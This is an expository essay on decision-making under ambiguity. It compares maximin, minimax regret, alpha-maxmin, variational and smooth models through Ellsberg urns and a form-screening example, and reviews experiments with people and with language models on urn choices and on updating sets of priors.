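In Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixtures, the coin is tossed after the ball is drawn, which evens out the payoffs for the two colours. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that a coin tossed before the draw does not have this effect. Their example is a person who knows little about the weather abroad and can bet on a warm day in Athens or in Beijing. If a coin decides between the two bets, she still does not know the odds of the bet she ends up with, and she has to think about two cities instead of one. They therefore expect her to value the coin toss no more than the better of the two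 bets.

The maximin rule also does not handle an example of Mark Machina's well. A box has 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple, and one ball is drawn at random. One bet pays $100 for red, $200 for blue, $100 for green and nothing for purple, so its value depends on both unknown splits. Another pays $100 for red or blue, $200 for green and nothing for purple, so its value depends only on the green-purple split. People tend to prefer the second bet, but if the set of priors allows every split and utility is proportional to money, both bets have a worst-case expected payoff of $50 and the rule ranks them equally.

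Raiffa's supporters reply that the order of the coin toss and the ball draw cannot matter, because neither affects the other and the chance of a match is one half either way. The arithmetic is correct, and it answers a player who is choosing a plan, but it does not help one who reconsiders after the coin has landed. As Kuzmics and colleagues note, she then faces a bet on green with unknown odds, would like to toss again, and may keep tossing until she gives up and bets on white. She needs a way to commit to the coin's result.

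Other parties may be able to exploit an ambiguity-averse decision-maker who cannot randomise between actions. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) shows that an employer can profit from leaving such a worker unsure which terms will apply, but not if the worker can randomise.

Developers can easily commit a system to a random choice by having it draw a random number for each form and act on it without further deliberation. The objection is therefore stronger for an AI system than for a person at an urn, unless whoever chooses the forms can see the random number first. In that case the order of events matters, because that person can send a form that suits the method that was not drawn.

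Readers of Soares's posts extended his argument by supposing that a separate fair coin decides which of his two tickets the agent may buy. If she must answer before that toss, she accepts, because the plan earns 5 cents on average for any probability of heads on the tickets' coin. If she sees the toss first, she refuses whichever ticket she gets. An agent who chooses one strategy in advance and sticks to it will therefore buy the ticket, as a Bayesian would. This fits Kuzmics's result that a person who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if she held a single prior. One reader objected that the agent might know that only the heads ticket will ever be for sale, in which case she has nothing to balance it against and refuses it even in advance. This is true, but a Bayesian who expects tails would also refuse it, so the refusal does not distinguish the two agents.

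Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, find the same thing in markets. The wide range of prices at which investors don't trade arises when they see the price before they act. With limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell at prices fixed beforehand, an ambiguity-averse investor's behaviour can't be distinguished from that of one who maximises expected utility. A simple case suggests why. If the price of the ticket on red will be 45 or 55 cents with equal probability, an order to buy at 45 and sell at 55 earns 5 cents on average whatever the probability of red, so the ambiguity-averse investor has no reason to stay out.

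The maximin rule is still needed when a coin is available. If the developers have only G and S, using S on a share q of the forms lowers the worst case from 60 to 60 − 9q, so the rule still selects G every time. Randomising removes ambiguity only when the options have opposite weaknesses, as S and T do. Where the agent's choice matches a Bayesian's, that Bayesian holds the least favourable prior.

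### Four other ways to score a policy

Several rules still use more than one prior but give the worst one less influence. In the table, p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and utility is the number of correct forms out of a hundred.

| Rule | Score of an option | Choice between G and S |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | largest shortfall from the best available option (lower is better) | S, by 9 to 29.5 |
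| Alpha-maxmin | α × lowest EU + (1 − α) × highest EU | S if α is below 0.77 |
| Variational preferences | lowest value of EU(prior) + c(prior) | S if the penalty c is steep enough |
| Smooth ambiguity | average of φ(EU) over a distribution μ on the priors | S with a uniform μ, unless φ is extremely curved |

**Minimax regret.** G's largest regret is at p = 0.9, where it gets 29.5 fewer forms right than S. S's largest regret is at p = 0.2, where it gets 9 fewer right than G. Without randomising, the rule selects S because its largest regret is smaller. If the developers instead use S on a randomly chosen share q of the forms and G on the rest, the regret is 9q at p = 0.2 and 29.5(1 − q) at p = 0.9. These are equal when q = 29.5/38.5, or about 77%, which reduces the largest regret to 6.9 forms.

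The rule gives weight to the gains that the maximin rule ignores, but its comparison of two options depends on what else is available. If T is added to the menu, it gets 84 right at p = 0.2, so the regret of S there rises from 9 to 33. The largest regret of G is still 29.5 and that of T is 44, so without randomising, the rule now selects G. Adding T has reversed the choice between S and G, even though it gives no information about p and T itself won't be used. A Bayesian avoids this reversal because the best result available at each p is the same whichever method she picks, so subtracting it from every score leaves her ranking unchanged.

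Minimax regret also explains Ellsberg's choices poorly. Suppose the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a player must choose which urn to bet on for red, either choice has a maximum regret of 0.1, so she is indifferent. If the known urn has 49 red balls instead of 50, she prefers the unknown one. Minimax regret doesn't fix the problem of fragile guarantees either. Ball and Kattwinkel discuss a seller who knows that her buyer's valuation is between $50 and $100. She can keep her average regret to about $35 by setting her price at random. But if the buyer's valuation is $49.99, he never buys and her regret rises to $49.99.

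**Alpha-maxmin** averages the worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst. S is worth 51α + 89.5(1 − α) = 89.5 − 38.5α, which exceeds 60 when α is below about 0.77. A player prefers the known urn when α is above one half, so a developer with α = 0.6 would make Ellsberg's choices and still use S.

The scores still depend only on the two extremes. As in Nehring's urn example, a weight above one half is equivalent to using the plain maximin rule on a narrower range. For the forms, a weight of two-thirds gives the same scores as a range from 0.43 to 0.67. The developer therefore has to choose a weight instead of a range, and a weight below one half makes her seek ambiguity, which violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion.

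The weight also has moral consequences when outcomes fall on different people. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the alpha-maxmin rule to study a planner with enough resources to protect two of three buildings from an earthquake. If she fully protects two, exactly one building collapses. If she divides the protection equally, each building collapses with probability one-third. The average number of collapses is still one, but nobody knows how they are related, so there might always be exactly one, or there might be none two-thirds of the time and three the rest. In the model, favouring the equal division is associated with seeking ambiguity or risk, and favouring the unequal one with avoiding ambiguity about the total. Developers of systems that decide people's cases may face a similar conflict between a predictable total and an equal chance for everyone.

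**Variational preferences.** Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 2006 that an agent attach a penalty to each prior, low for those she trusts and high for those she finds far-fetched. She scores an option by adding each prior's penalty to the option's expected utility under that prior and taking the minimum, so a far-fetched prior determines the score only if the option does very badly under it. The maximin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero for priors in the set and infinite for all others.

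Suppose half the training forms were of type X, and let the penalty be k times the relative entropy of the true share p from one half. With k = 100, the minimum for S occurs near p = 0.37, where S gets 60.1 forms right and the penalty adds 3.6, for a total of 63.8, so the developers use S. With k = 30, the minimum is 56.8, at the edge of the range, so they use G. The choice switches at about k = 48. Ball and Kattwinkel's repair for fragile guarantees belongs to the same family, because if the original set is convex, their enlarged set leads to the same policy as a penalty proportional to a prior's distance from the original set.

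The agent gives up part of certainty independence, the axiom that made a maximin choice independent of the size of the stakes. Suppose k = 100 and the batch grows to a thousand forms with a single p. G now gets 600 right, while S is valued at about 529, which is the 510 it gets right at p = 0.2 plus a penalty of about 19, so the developers switch to G. This may be reasonable, since more now depends on the unknown p, but they would have to consider the batch size when setting k.

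Hansen and Sargent also value these preferences because they can separate doubt about a prior from doubt about a model. A developer may trust her model of the forms but doubt her prior over p, or she may have a firm prior but doubt the model, for example because S may not be right on 95% of type X. Hansen and Sargent show how different penalties can express either doubt or both, whereas a single set of distributions over outcomes does not distinguish between them.

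Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published the **smooth ambiguity** model in 2005. The agent has a distribution μ over the possible priors. It computes an option's expected utility under each prior, transforms each value with a function φ, and averages the results, weighted by μ. *A new axiomatization for likelihood gambles* (2012) describes this as applying expected utility twice. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, it dislikes options whose expected utility varies from prior to prior.

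With a uniform μ and the square root for φ, S is as good as a certain 69.8 correct forms, so ambiguity lowers its value by less than half a form from its plain average of 70.25. If φ(x) = −e^(−ax), the developers choose G only when a is above about 0.25. As a grows without limit, the score approaches the worst case over all the values of p that μ allows, so the maximin rule is at one end of a scale and the Bayesian rule is at the other.

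*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives conditions under which the score stays within a fixed distance of expected utility under the average prior, and notes that the maximin rule has no comparable property. The two models also differ under slight ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) contrasts smooth models, in which more ambiguity aversion acts much like more risk aversion, with kinked ones such as the maximin rule. Suppose the unknown urn has either 40 or 60 red balls. A maximin player would give up 10 red balls in the known urn to avoid the unknown one, while a smooth player with the square root for φ and equal probabilities would give up half a ball. If the unknown urn has either 49 or 51, the maximin player would give up one ball and the smooth player 1/200 of a ball.

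The main drawback is that the agent must supply μ, which brings back the difficulty that led people to use sets of priors. For example, every concave φ selects G under the earlier prior that gave p = 0.2 a probability of 6/7. The agent must also choose φ. *The continuous-time pre-commitment KMM problem in incomplete markets* (2022) notes another problem, which is that an investor using the original model may later want to abandon her own plan.

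### How correlated bets lead to the smooth model

A Bayesian with many bets on one unknown distribution uses nearly the same formula. Let W(p) be the expected utility of a whole batch if the share of red balls is p. Before she knows p, she averages W(p) over her prior. For two draws, writing u(k) for the utility of k wins,

W(p) = (1 − p)² u(0) + 2p(1 − p) u(1) + p² u(2)

A single bet on red wins with probability p, so W is a function of that bet's expected utility, and W is concave if the player is risk-averse. W therefore corresponds to φ, and the prior corresponds to μ. For bets that either win or lose, this correspondence is exact for any number of draws above one, although W changes with the number of draws.

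If utility depends on the share of draws she wins, as in Schneeweiss's calculation, W(p) approaches u(p) as the number of draws grows. Bets with more than two possible payoffs fit the smooth form only in this limit, because for small batches W also depends on how variable the payoffs are. The table uses a uniform prior and sets utility equal to the square root of the share won.

| Draws from one urn | Known urn | Unknown urn |
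|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.569 |
| 10 | 0.697 | 0.646 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.665 |
| No limit | 0.707 | 0.667 |

The last row contains the square root of ½ and the average of √p. A smooth-model agent with a uniform μ and the square root as φ would assign these values to a single draw. She treats one bet as an ordinary risk-averse person treats an endless series of bets on the same urn. Schneeweiss's limit for quadratic utility, which he published six years before the smooth model appeared, is also a smooth-model score.

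For a large batch with a single p, then, a Bayesian and a smooth agent can have the same beliefs and curvature and choose the same method. With exponential utility, for example, both switch from S to G when the curvature passes about 0.25. The dispute is therefore narrower than the contrast between one prior and many suggests. But a smooth agent may still avoid ambiguity where a Bayesian has little or no reason to, such as when every correct form earns the same fee or there is only one form. A smooth agent who scores each form separately is also as cautious when every form has its own p as when all forms share one.

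## Which account fits the choices of people and language models

A choice between Ellsberg's two urns can't show why a person prefers the known one. Halevy and Feltkamp's player chooses it because several bets on one unknown mix would make her total winnings less predictable, while a maximin player does so because she judges each bet by the worst mix she considers possible. Bets on which the two players would choose differently are a better test, and economists have tried several of them in the laboratory. Researchers have also begun to give urn problems to language models, but the models may only be repeating what people have written about these problems.

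### An urn that a lottery fills

Suppose the experimenter tosses a fair coin out of the player's sight and fills a third urn with 100 red balls if it lands heads, or 100 black balls if it lands tails. The player knows this procedure, so she can calculate that a bet on red wins with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Economists call this step the reduction of compound lotteries, in which a person replaces a lottery over lotteries with a single lottery that has the same final odds. A maximin player who does this is indifferent between the known urn and the third urn, because red has a probability of exactly ½ in both. She ranks the unknown urn below them, as in Ellsberg's problem.

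The correlated-bets account ranks the urns differently. Two draws from the third urn pay either $200 or nothing, since both balls must have the same colour. With two draws, the player's dislike of an urn equals the variance of p, V, multiplied by the curvature of her utility function. For a prior that treats the colours alike, V is at most 1/4, which is its value for the third urn. The player therefore never ranks the third urn above the unknown urn, and she ranks them equally only if she believes that the unknown urn is also all red or all black.

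The table also includes a milder lottery, in which the experimenter draws a ticket numbered from 0 to 100 to decide how many balls are red. The maximin values assume that the probability of red in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. The other column uses square-root utility, with a uniform prior for the unknown urn.

| Urn | Maximin value of one draw | Single-prior value of two draws |
|---|---|---|
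| Known: 50 red, 50 black | 0.5 | 8.54 |
| Unknown | 0.4 | 8.05 |
| Ticket decides the mix | 0.5 | 8.05 |
| Coin decides: all red or all black | 0.5 | 7.07 |

In 2007 Yoram Halevy published an experiment that compared people's attitudes to unknown urns with their attitudes to compound lotteries. According to the summary in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022), people's choices were often inconsistent with the reduction of compound lotteries, and those who disliked the unknown urn tended to dislike compound lotteries too. People give somewhat different values when asked about the same bet twice, and this noise makes two attitudes look less closely related than they are. Gillen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a correction for this measurement error and found that the correlation between the two attitudes may be close to 1.

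The maximin rule combined with reduction gives no reason to expect such a link, because it allows a person to dislike the unknown urn but not the urns that a lottery fills. The correlated-bets account predicts the link because both dislikes depend on the curvature of the person's utility function, so a person with a more curved function should have more of each.

But people may just dislike bets that take several steps to work out. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in a later version of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, asked people to value two gambles on the known urn. One paid if a single ball had the colour they chose, and the other paid if two balls, drawn with replacement, matched. Both gambles have a known ½ chance of winning, yet subjects on average valued the single draw more, which neither account explains.

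The correlation is therefore stronger evidence against maximin with reduction than for correlated bets. How people rank the two lottery-filled urns would be more informative. Someone who only dislikes complexity has no obvious reason to prefer the urn with 101 possible mixes to the one with two, but under the correlated-bets account, anyone who is risk-averse must prefer the urn with 101.

### A bet that two draws match

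Jabarian and Lazarus's main experiment offers the matching bet on the unknown urn as well. If the share of red balls is p, the chance that two draws match is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

The last term can't be negative, so the unknown urn never gives a lower chance of winning than the known one. The chance is 52% if 60 of the 100 balls are red, 62.5% if 75 are, and 100% if all of them are.

The experiment ran on an online survey platform with 880 people chosen to represent the US population in age and gender. The researchers excluded 172 who failed a comprehension quiz or an attention check, or whose two valuations of the same gamble differed by more than $1. The other 708 valued each gamble, which paid $3 or nothing, by choosing between it and a list of sure amounts. On average, they valued a bet on the known urn 8.5% more than the matching bet on the unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus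 report in their introduction that 45% preferred the known urn, and in their abstract that 55% preferred "a risky act" to the ambiguous one.

This preference is hard to explain under either account. There is only one prize, so the correlated-bets player has no total that could become less predictable. Uncertainty about p here raises her average chance of winning to ½ + 2V, or two-thirds with a uniform prior. A habit suited to many such bets wouldn't explain the preference either. Whatever p is, each bet on the unknown urn is at least as likely to win as a bet on the known one, so a long series of them gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any total.

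For a maximin player, the worst mix is 50 red and 50 black, which makes the two urns equally good. She may be indifferent, but she can't strictly prefer the known urn, however wide her set of values for p, unless she thinks the two draws might come from different mixes. For example, a match would be impossible if someone replaced an urn full of red balls with one full of black balls between the draws. But the subjects knew that both balls came from the same urn, with replacement.

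Random errors could explain the 45% figure. A maximin player whose range includes an even mix should value the two gambles equally, so errors in her answers could put the known urn ahead almost half the time. The average premium of 8.5% is better evidence of a preference for the known urn, because errors that are as likely to raise a valuation as to lower it would not produce a premium. The result is much further from what we should see from a Bayesian with a uniform prior, who should value the unknown urn a good deal more than the known one.

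Some subjects may not have realised that a lopsided urn makes a match more likely. To check this, one treatment asked people to compare matching bets on two ambiguous urns, one more lopsided than the other. They correctly preferred the more lopsided urn. According to Jabarian and Lazarus, these people still favoured the known urn over the unknown one as strongly as people who had not made the comparison. They evidently understood how the mix affects a match but didn't apply that understanding when the other urn had known odds.

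The correlated-bets account also fails a more direct test. As the policy of alternating colours showed, a risk-averse player should prefer the unknown urn if she bets on a different colour in each of two draws. Yang and Yao tested this in 2017 by paying 50 yuan for a red first ball and another 50 for a white second ball. Jabarian and Lazarus report that up to 45% of the risk-averse subjects violated this prediction. Their choices also contradict every theory in which a person prefers an option that is better for her whatever the urn contains.

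These results count against the two accounts as explanations of behaviour but not as advice, since a rule may be sensible even if few people follow it. Neither rule tells anyone to pay extra for a matching bet on the known urn, and a person who wants the prize has no reason to do so. People's reactions to an explanation are some evidence about which choices they would defend. In an experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, 48.1% of subjects bet on a known 49% chance after seeing some sample draws, although Raiffa's coin toss would have given them 50%. Fewer people did so after watching explanatory videos. Some of Ellsberg's colleagues stood by their choices, but in their problem the unknown urn could have been worse.

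### Not knowing how two urns are related

A person may also be unsure how two unknown urns are related. Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, tell the player only that each of two urns contains two balls, each red or black. Someone draws one ball from each urn. The player can bet on the colour of the first ball or on whether the two balls have the same colour.

Suppose she would rather bet on red from the first urn than on "same", and on black from the first urn than on "different". No single prior allows both preferences. The probabilities of red and black add up to 1, as do those of "same" and "different", so red can't be more probable than "same" while black is more probable than "different". A person might still choose this way because only the two-urn bets depend on how the urns are related. "Different" is a poor bet if both urns lean towards the same colour, and "same"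 is a poor bet if they lean in opposite directions.

Neither account predicts this in its simplest form. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of red in the two urns. The chance that the balls match is

½ + 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½)

which is never further from ½ than p₁ is, because 2(p₂ − ½) lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a maximin player thinks that each share is between 0.4 and 0.6 and combines the two ranges by treating the urns as independent, as Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest. Her worst case is 0.4 for either bet on one urn, but 0.48 for "same" and also for "different". She should therefore prefer the two-urn bets.

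A correlated-bets player should lean the same way. If she treats red and black alike, each bet on one urn has an average chance of ½ of winning. At least one of the bets on "same" and "different" must have an average chance of ½ or more, and its chance of winning varies no more with the contents of the urns than p₁ does. So with two rounds of draws from the same urns, she likes that bet at least as much as a bet on one urn.

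The maximin rule can produce the pattern if the player's set of priors is vague about the relation between the urns rather than their contents. Suppose she thinks each urn is equally likely to hold two red balls or two black ones, but has no idea whether both urns hold the same colour. Drawing red from the first urn then has a probability of exactly ½, while the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. She therefore avoids both two-urn bets, as the pattern requires.

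Epstein and Halevy ran experiments in 2013, 2014 and 2015 in which people chose between bets on urns. To distinguish a real preference from indifference, they asked about each pair of bets three times: with both prizes at $25, with only the first raised to $26, and with only the second raised to $26. A subject who takes the $25 bet over the $26 one must strictly prefer it. People were sensitive to missing information about how the urns were related. Their aversion to this kind of ambiguity was only partly linked to their aversion to a single urn with unknown contents, so a theory that measures a person's attitude to ambiguity with one number would miss part of it. Epstein and Halevy add that investors who don't know how returns are related may gain less from diversification than standard theory implies.

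### How strong and how common the aversion is

In most experiments with Ellsberg's urns, people show ambiguity aversion. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve note in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that this aversion is stronger when the option with known odds is shown next to the one with unknown odds, and when the known chance of winning is moderate or high.

Their own experiment replaced the three-colour urn with a deck of cards. They varied the share of red cards to find the share at which each subject was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and the share at which she was indifferent between the two bets that each win on two colours. Someone who considers black and white equally likely should be indifferent at one-third in both cases. A maximin player who considers every mix of black and white possible would prefer red to black however few red cards there were, so her first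 indifference point is zero and her second is one-half.

Three questions were enough to place each point in one of eight intervals. Treating black and white as equally likely was the rule that best predicted the choices, although the researchers had expected substantial ambiguity aversion. In a second version, they reworded the bets, for example replacing "not red" with "black and white". In a third, they removed pairs of questions that could have let subjects cancel out the ambiguity by betting on black in one and white in the other. Neither change revealed much more aversion.

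They also fitted a model in which everyone has consistent preferences but makes errors. In the best fit, subjects gave the answer that matched their preferences 90% of the time when that answer leaned towards avoiding ambiguity, and 80% of the time when it leaned towards seeking it. They could reject a version without ambiguity aversion at the 10% significance level but not at the 5% level.

This is good evidence against extreme pessimism but not against a moderate use of the maximin rule. A player using that rule might consider between 25 and 35 black balls possible among 60, the narrower of the two sets used earlier for Ellsberg's urn. If she keeps the same proportions as the share of red cards changes, she will be indifferent at 29.4% red in the first comparison and 36.8% in the second. Binmore and colleagues counted anyone whose two answers lay between 28.6% and 37.5% as treating the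 colours as equally likely, so they would have classified her with the Bayesians.

Binmore and colleagues suggest that their procedure may have reduced ambiguity aversion by removing suspicion, since the experimenter counted out the cards in front of the subjects and used a shuffling machine. Someone who suspects that the experimenter wants her to lose sees herself as playing against an opponent as well as choosing under unknown odds, so preparing for the worst mix of cards may be justified, even for a Bayesian. An experiment that doesn't deal with this suspicion can make people look averse to ambiguity when they are only wary of the experimenter.

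Dembo, Kariv, Polisson and Quah analyse a wider range of choices in *Ever since Ellsberg*. Each of 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in a different state. Subjects knew that the second state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 was divided between the first and third. Because prices changed between decisions, the researchers could test the consistency of each subject's choices without assuming a particular utility function.

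Each subject received a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means that her choices are consistent with a theory if we allow that she wasted up to 10% of her budget. No subject was perfectly consistent with expected utility under equal probabilities. However, the scores for expected utility were distributed in almost the same way in a matching experiment where subjects were told all three probabilities, so this result doesn't show that ambiguity makes people less rational.

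The theories did differ in how many subjects they could describe:

| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Equal probabilities, without requiring expected utility | 44.8% |
| The better of the previous two for each subject | 50.0% |
| Any theory that treats the two uncertain states alike and prefers better odds | 68.2% |

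Alpha-maxmin fit 42.9% of subjects better than equal probabilities did, while equal probabilities fit 44.8% better. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half, which indicates mild ambiguity aversion. Alpha-maxmin and the plain maximin rule imply that a person will buy equal amounts of the two uncertain securities over a range of prices, because this protects her completely from ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* includes Halevy and Feltkamp's model among the smooth models, which imply that she will buy equal amounts only at a few exact prices. The researchers could not test the smooth models as directly, because the data don't separate a person's ambiguity aversion from the scale of her utility.

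People vary so much that a theory that fits the average subject may describe few individuals well. Some subjects make choices close to a Bayesian's, and others make choices close to those of a mildly pessimistic rule. Almost a third of all subjects score below 0.9 even on the broadest theory in the table.

### Language models and the urns

A language model's training text includes many discussions of Ellsberg's problem, usually with the answer most people give. A model that chooses the known urn may therefore be repeating that answer. It may also have learned from ordinary language to associate "unknown" with "bad" in general, or it may be responding to something in the prompt. A model could choose the known urn for any of these reasons without having a set of priors or a concave utility function.

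*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on questions from the psychology of decision-making, asking each question 100 times. Six questions concerned preferences, including one based on Ellsberg's problem, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimating a probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the typical human error in most of its answers on five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus on four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three each. The older Claude 2 did so on only one. On the belief questions, by contrast, larger and newer models made such errors less often, and most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to each of the ten were correct.

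These totals also cover attitudes to losses and other matters, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguity. But they make it less likely that the models' humanlike preferences came from an inability to calculate. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback is partly responsible, since it rewards answers that people like. They also found that telling the models to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made the answers somewhat more rational. That prompt names the rule to follow, so the improvement doesn't show which rule the models would use without it.

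Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Sparks of Rationality*. They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, with most of the detailed analysis on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The prompt offered two gambles with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and the other with unknown odds. They describe the result as "near-complete ambiguity aversion", although they had worded the prompt to avoid favouring either option. One model, however, tended to follow the order in which the prompt listed the options.

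The same Qwen3 model was close to risk-neutral. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds, it switched sharply where the two had equal expected value. This counts against the correlated-bets explanation, which depends on risk aversion, while the maximin rule fits the choice.

However, the test can't distinguish a strong aversion to ambiguity from a habit of breaking ties in favour of known odds. The two gambles have the same expected value for anyone who considers the unknown mix equally likely to favour either side. A model that is indifferent between them but always picks the gamble with stated odds would look just as averse as one that would give up much expected value to avoid the unknown mix. Lowering the known chance to 49% or 45% would distinguish the two models, as it did for Ellsberg's subjects.

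The model's choice also depended on emotional cues. Tak and colleagues prompted the model to act sad and found that it chose the known gamble slightly more often. When they added a vector representing sadness to its internal activations, it chose the known gamble less often, especially when the stakes were high. Studies of people have found that sadness weakens ambiguity aversion, which matches the second result but not the first. The model's attitude to ambiguity doesn't look much like a settled preference, because the same emotion shifted it in opposite directions depending on how the researchers introduced it.

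The models' written reasoning also suggests that they sometimes try to work out the purpose of a question. In one example, a larger Qwen3 model was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it couldn't receive money, considered what answer the user might expect, and settled on "Indifferent". It then answered that it preferred the $30. If a model can reason like this about such an easy choice, its answer to a famous puzzle may have little to do with how it would treat unknown odds in a task.

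Some studies use Ellsberg's urns without testing for ambiguity aversion at all. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how reliably GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the option with the highest expected utility. His model assumes that

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(α × its expected utility)

so that α = 0 means choosing at random and a very large α means always choosing the best option. (This α is unrelated to the weight in alpha-maxmin.) For GPT-4o, the 30 urn gambles had prizes from $0 to $3, and *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* describes how they fell into three levels of ambiguity, the lowest of which gave the exact number of balls of each colour. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a systematic effect on α for GPT-4o but not for Claude.

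Helzner says this method can't test for ambiguity aversion because it assumes a single prior. If a model avoided gambles with unknown odds, the method could only represent this as pessimistic beliefs or less reliable choices. A companion page, *From Insurance to Urns*, warns against confusing a study that uses Ellsberg-style gambles with a test of Ellsberg's paradox.

Research on attitudes to risk suggests ways to find out how much of a model's behaviour comes from its training text. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) uses newly written scenarios with three options instead of the usual two, so that the models can't have seen them before. It then repeats the decisions as bare mathematical expressions. New scenarios prevent a model from recalling a particular answer, but not from using attitudes it has picked up from language in general. The mathematical version removes more of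 that influence. A mathematical version of an urn problem could state only that p lies between 0 and 1, without words like "unknown" or "gamble".

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a way to check whether models copy the majority. The researchers told models about an experiment on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In one version of the description, most participants had turned down a lottery with equal gains and losses, and in the other most had accepted it. The researchers also varied the reported number of participants (43 or 10,583). To adapt this test to urns, researchers could tell a model that most people preferred the unknown urn. If the model then switched to that urn, its original choice would be weak evidence of any attitude to ambiguity.

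The matching bet would be useful here too, because it is less familiar than Ellsberg's problem and the unknown urn is never worse than the known one. A model that can calculate p² + (1 − p)² correctly but still pays more for the known urn isn't applying either rule. The models in these studies are much older or smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so their choices are a poor guide to those of current systems.

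## How each rule should learn as inputs arrive

Most of the people and models in these experiments made a choice and then learned nothing that could change it. A screening system, however, keeps receiving forms, and somebody may tell it which answers were right. A Bayesian who can change course can gain from this feedback and has no reason to abandon a good plan. She calculates a plan's expected utility by averaging its expected utilities after each thing she might learn, weighted by the probability of learning it. A plan that is best after every possible piece of news is therefore best beforehand. This is dynamic consistency, which means still preferring, after new information, the plan one preferred before.

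This may not hold for an agent with a set of priors. Her value for a plan is the lowest such sum under any single prior, which can be higher than the sum she gets by taking the worst prior separately for each piece of news.

### Updating every prior in the set

The most direct extension of Bayes' rule is to apply it to each prior in the set and judge every option by the worst of the resulting distributions. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) shows how this goes wrong in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. It also gives a practical version of the example, in which climate scientists agree on a one-third chance that the climate is only slightly sensitive to carbon dioxide but cannot divide the other two-thirds between medium and high sensitivity.

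In the urn, red has a probability of 1/3 and black has a probability x, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a ball and tells the player only whether it is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the updated probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + x), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the updated probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The table gives the lowest probability of winning for two bets.

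| Bet | Before the news | Told "not yellow" | Told "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

Before the draw, the player prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she prefers red, and if she learns that it is yellow, she is indifferent because both bets have won. She can predict all this before the draw. The bet on black or yellow had known odds because every missing black ball meant an extra yellow one. Once yellow is ruled out, the extra yellow balls no longer make up for the missing black ones, so the odds of winning that bet are unknown.

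Maximum-likelihood updating avoids this reversal but produces another. Under this rule, she keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability. "Not yellow" is most probable if the urn has no yellow balls, so she keeps only x = 2/3 and continues to prefer black. But if yellow pays nothing on either bet, she first prefers red, worth 1/3, to black, worth 0, and switches to black after the news.

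*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) compares these two pairs of bets, using an urn with 120 balls. In our urn, once yellow is impossible, both pairs become the same choice between red and black. Ellsberg's player wanted red when yellow paid nothing and black when yellow paid $100. Consequentialism, the principle of considering only what can still happen, requires her to choose the same colour both times and abandon one of her plans.

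Ambiguity-averse people therefore generally have to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had subjects make choices before and after a signal about a three-colour urn. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles, while most ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one.

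### News that makes the agent less certain

Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities for what the agent wants to predict, which is called dilation. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an abstract example, which we restate here with forms. Two-thirds of the forms are complete and the rest lack a page. Each form has a stamp, A or B, and the system knows nothing about how common each stamp is or how the stamps relate to missing pages.

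Before it sees the stamp, the system should guess "complete", which is right two-thirds of the time. Once it sees stamp A, the probability that the form is complete could be anything from 0 to 1, because every form with that stamp might be complete or every one might lack a page. The same is true of stamp B. Under the maximin rule, the system should then choose between the two answers by tossing a coin. Because it does this whichever stamp it sees, it is right half the time overall instead of two-thirds, so its developers would do better to cover the stamps.

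The wider range is justified, because the developers know how often forms in general are complete, but not how often forms with stamp A are. The harm comes from applying the worst case to each stamp separately. Grünwald and Halpern explain this with two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In the first, the bookie chooses a distribution from the set before anyone sees the stamp. Two-thirds of all forms must be complete, so he cannot make "complete" a bad guess for both stamps, and the agent should ignore the stamp. In the second, he chooses after seeing the stamp and can make "complete" a bad guess whichever stamp it is, so the agent should update every prior and toss the coin.

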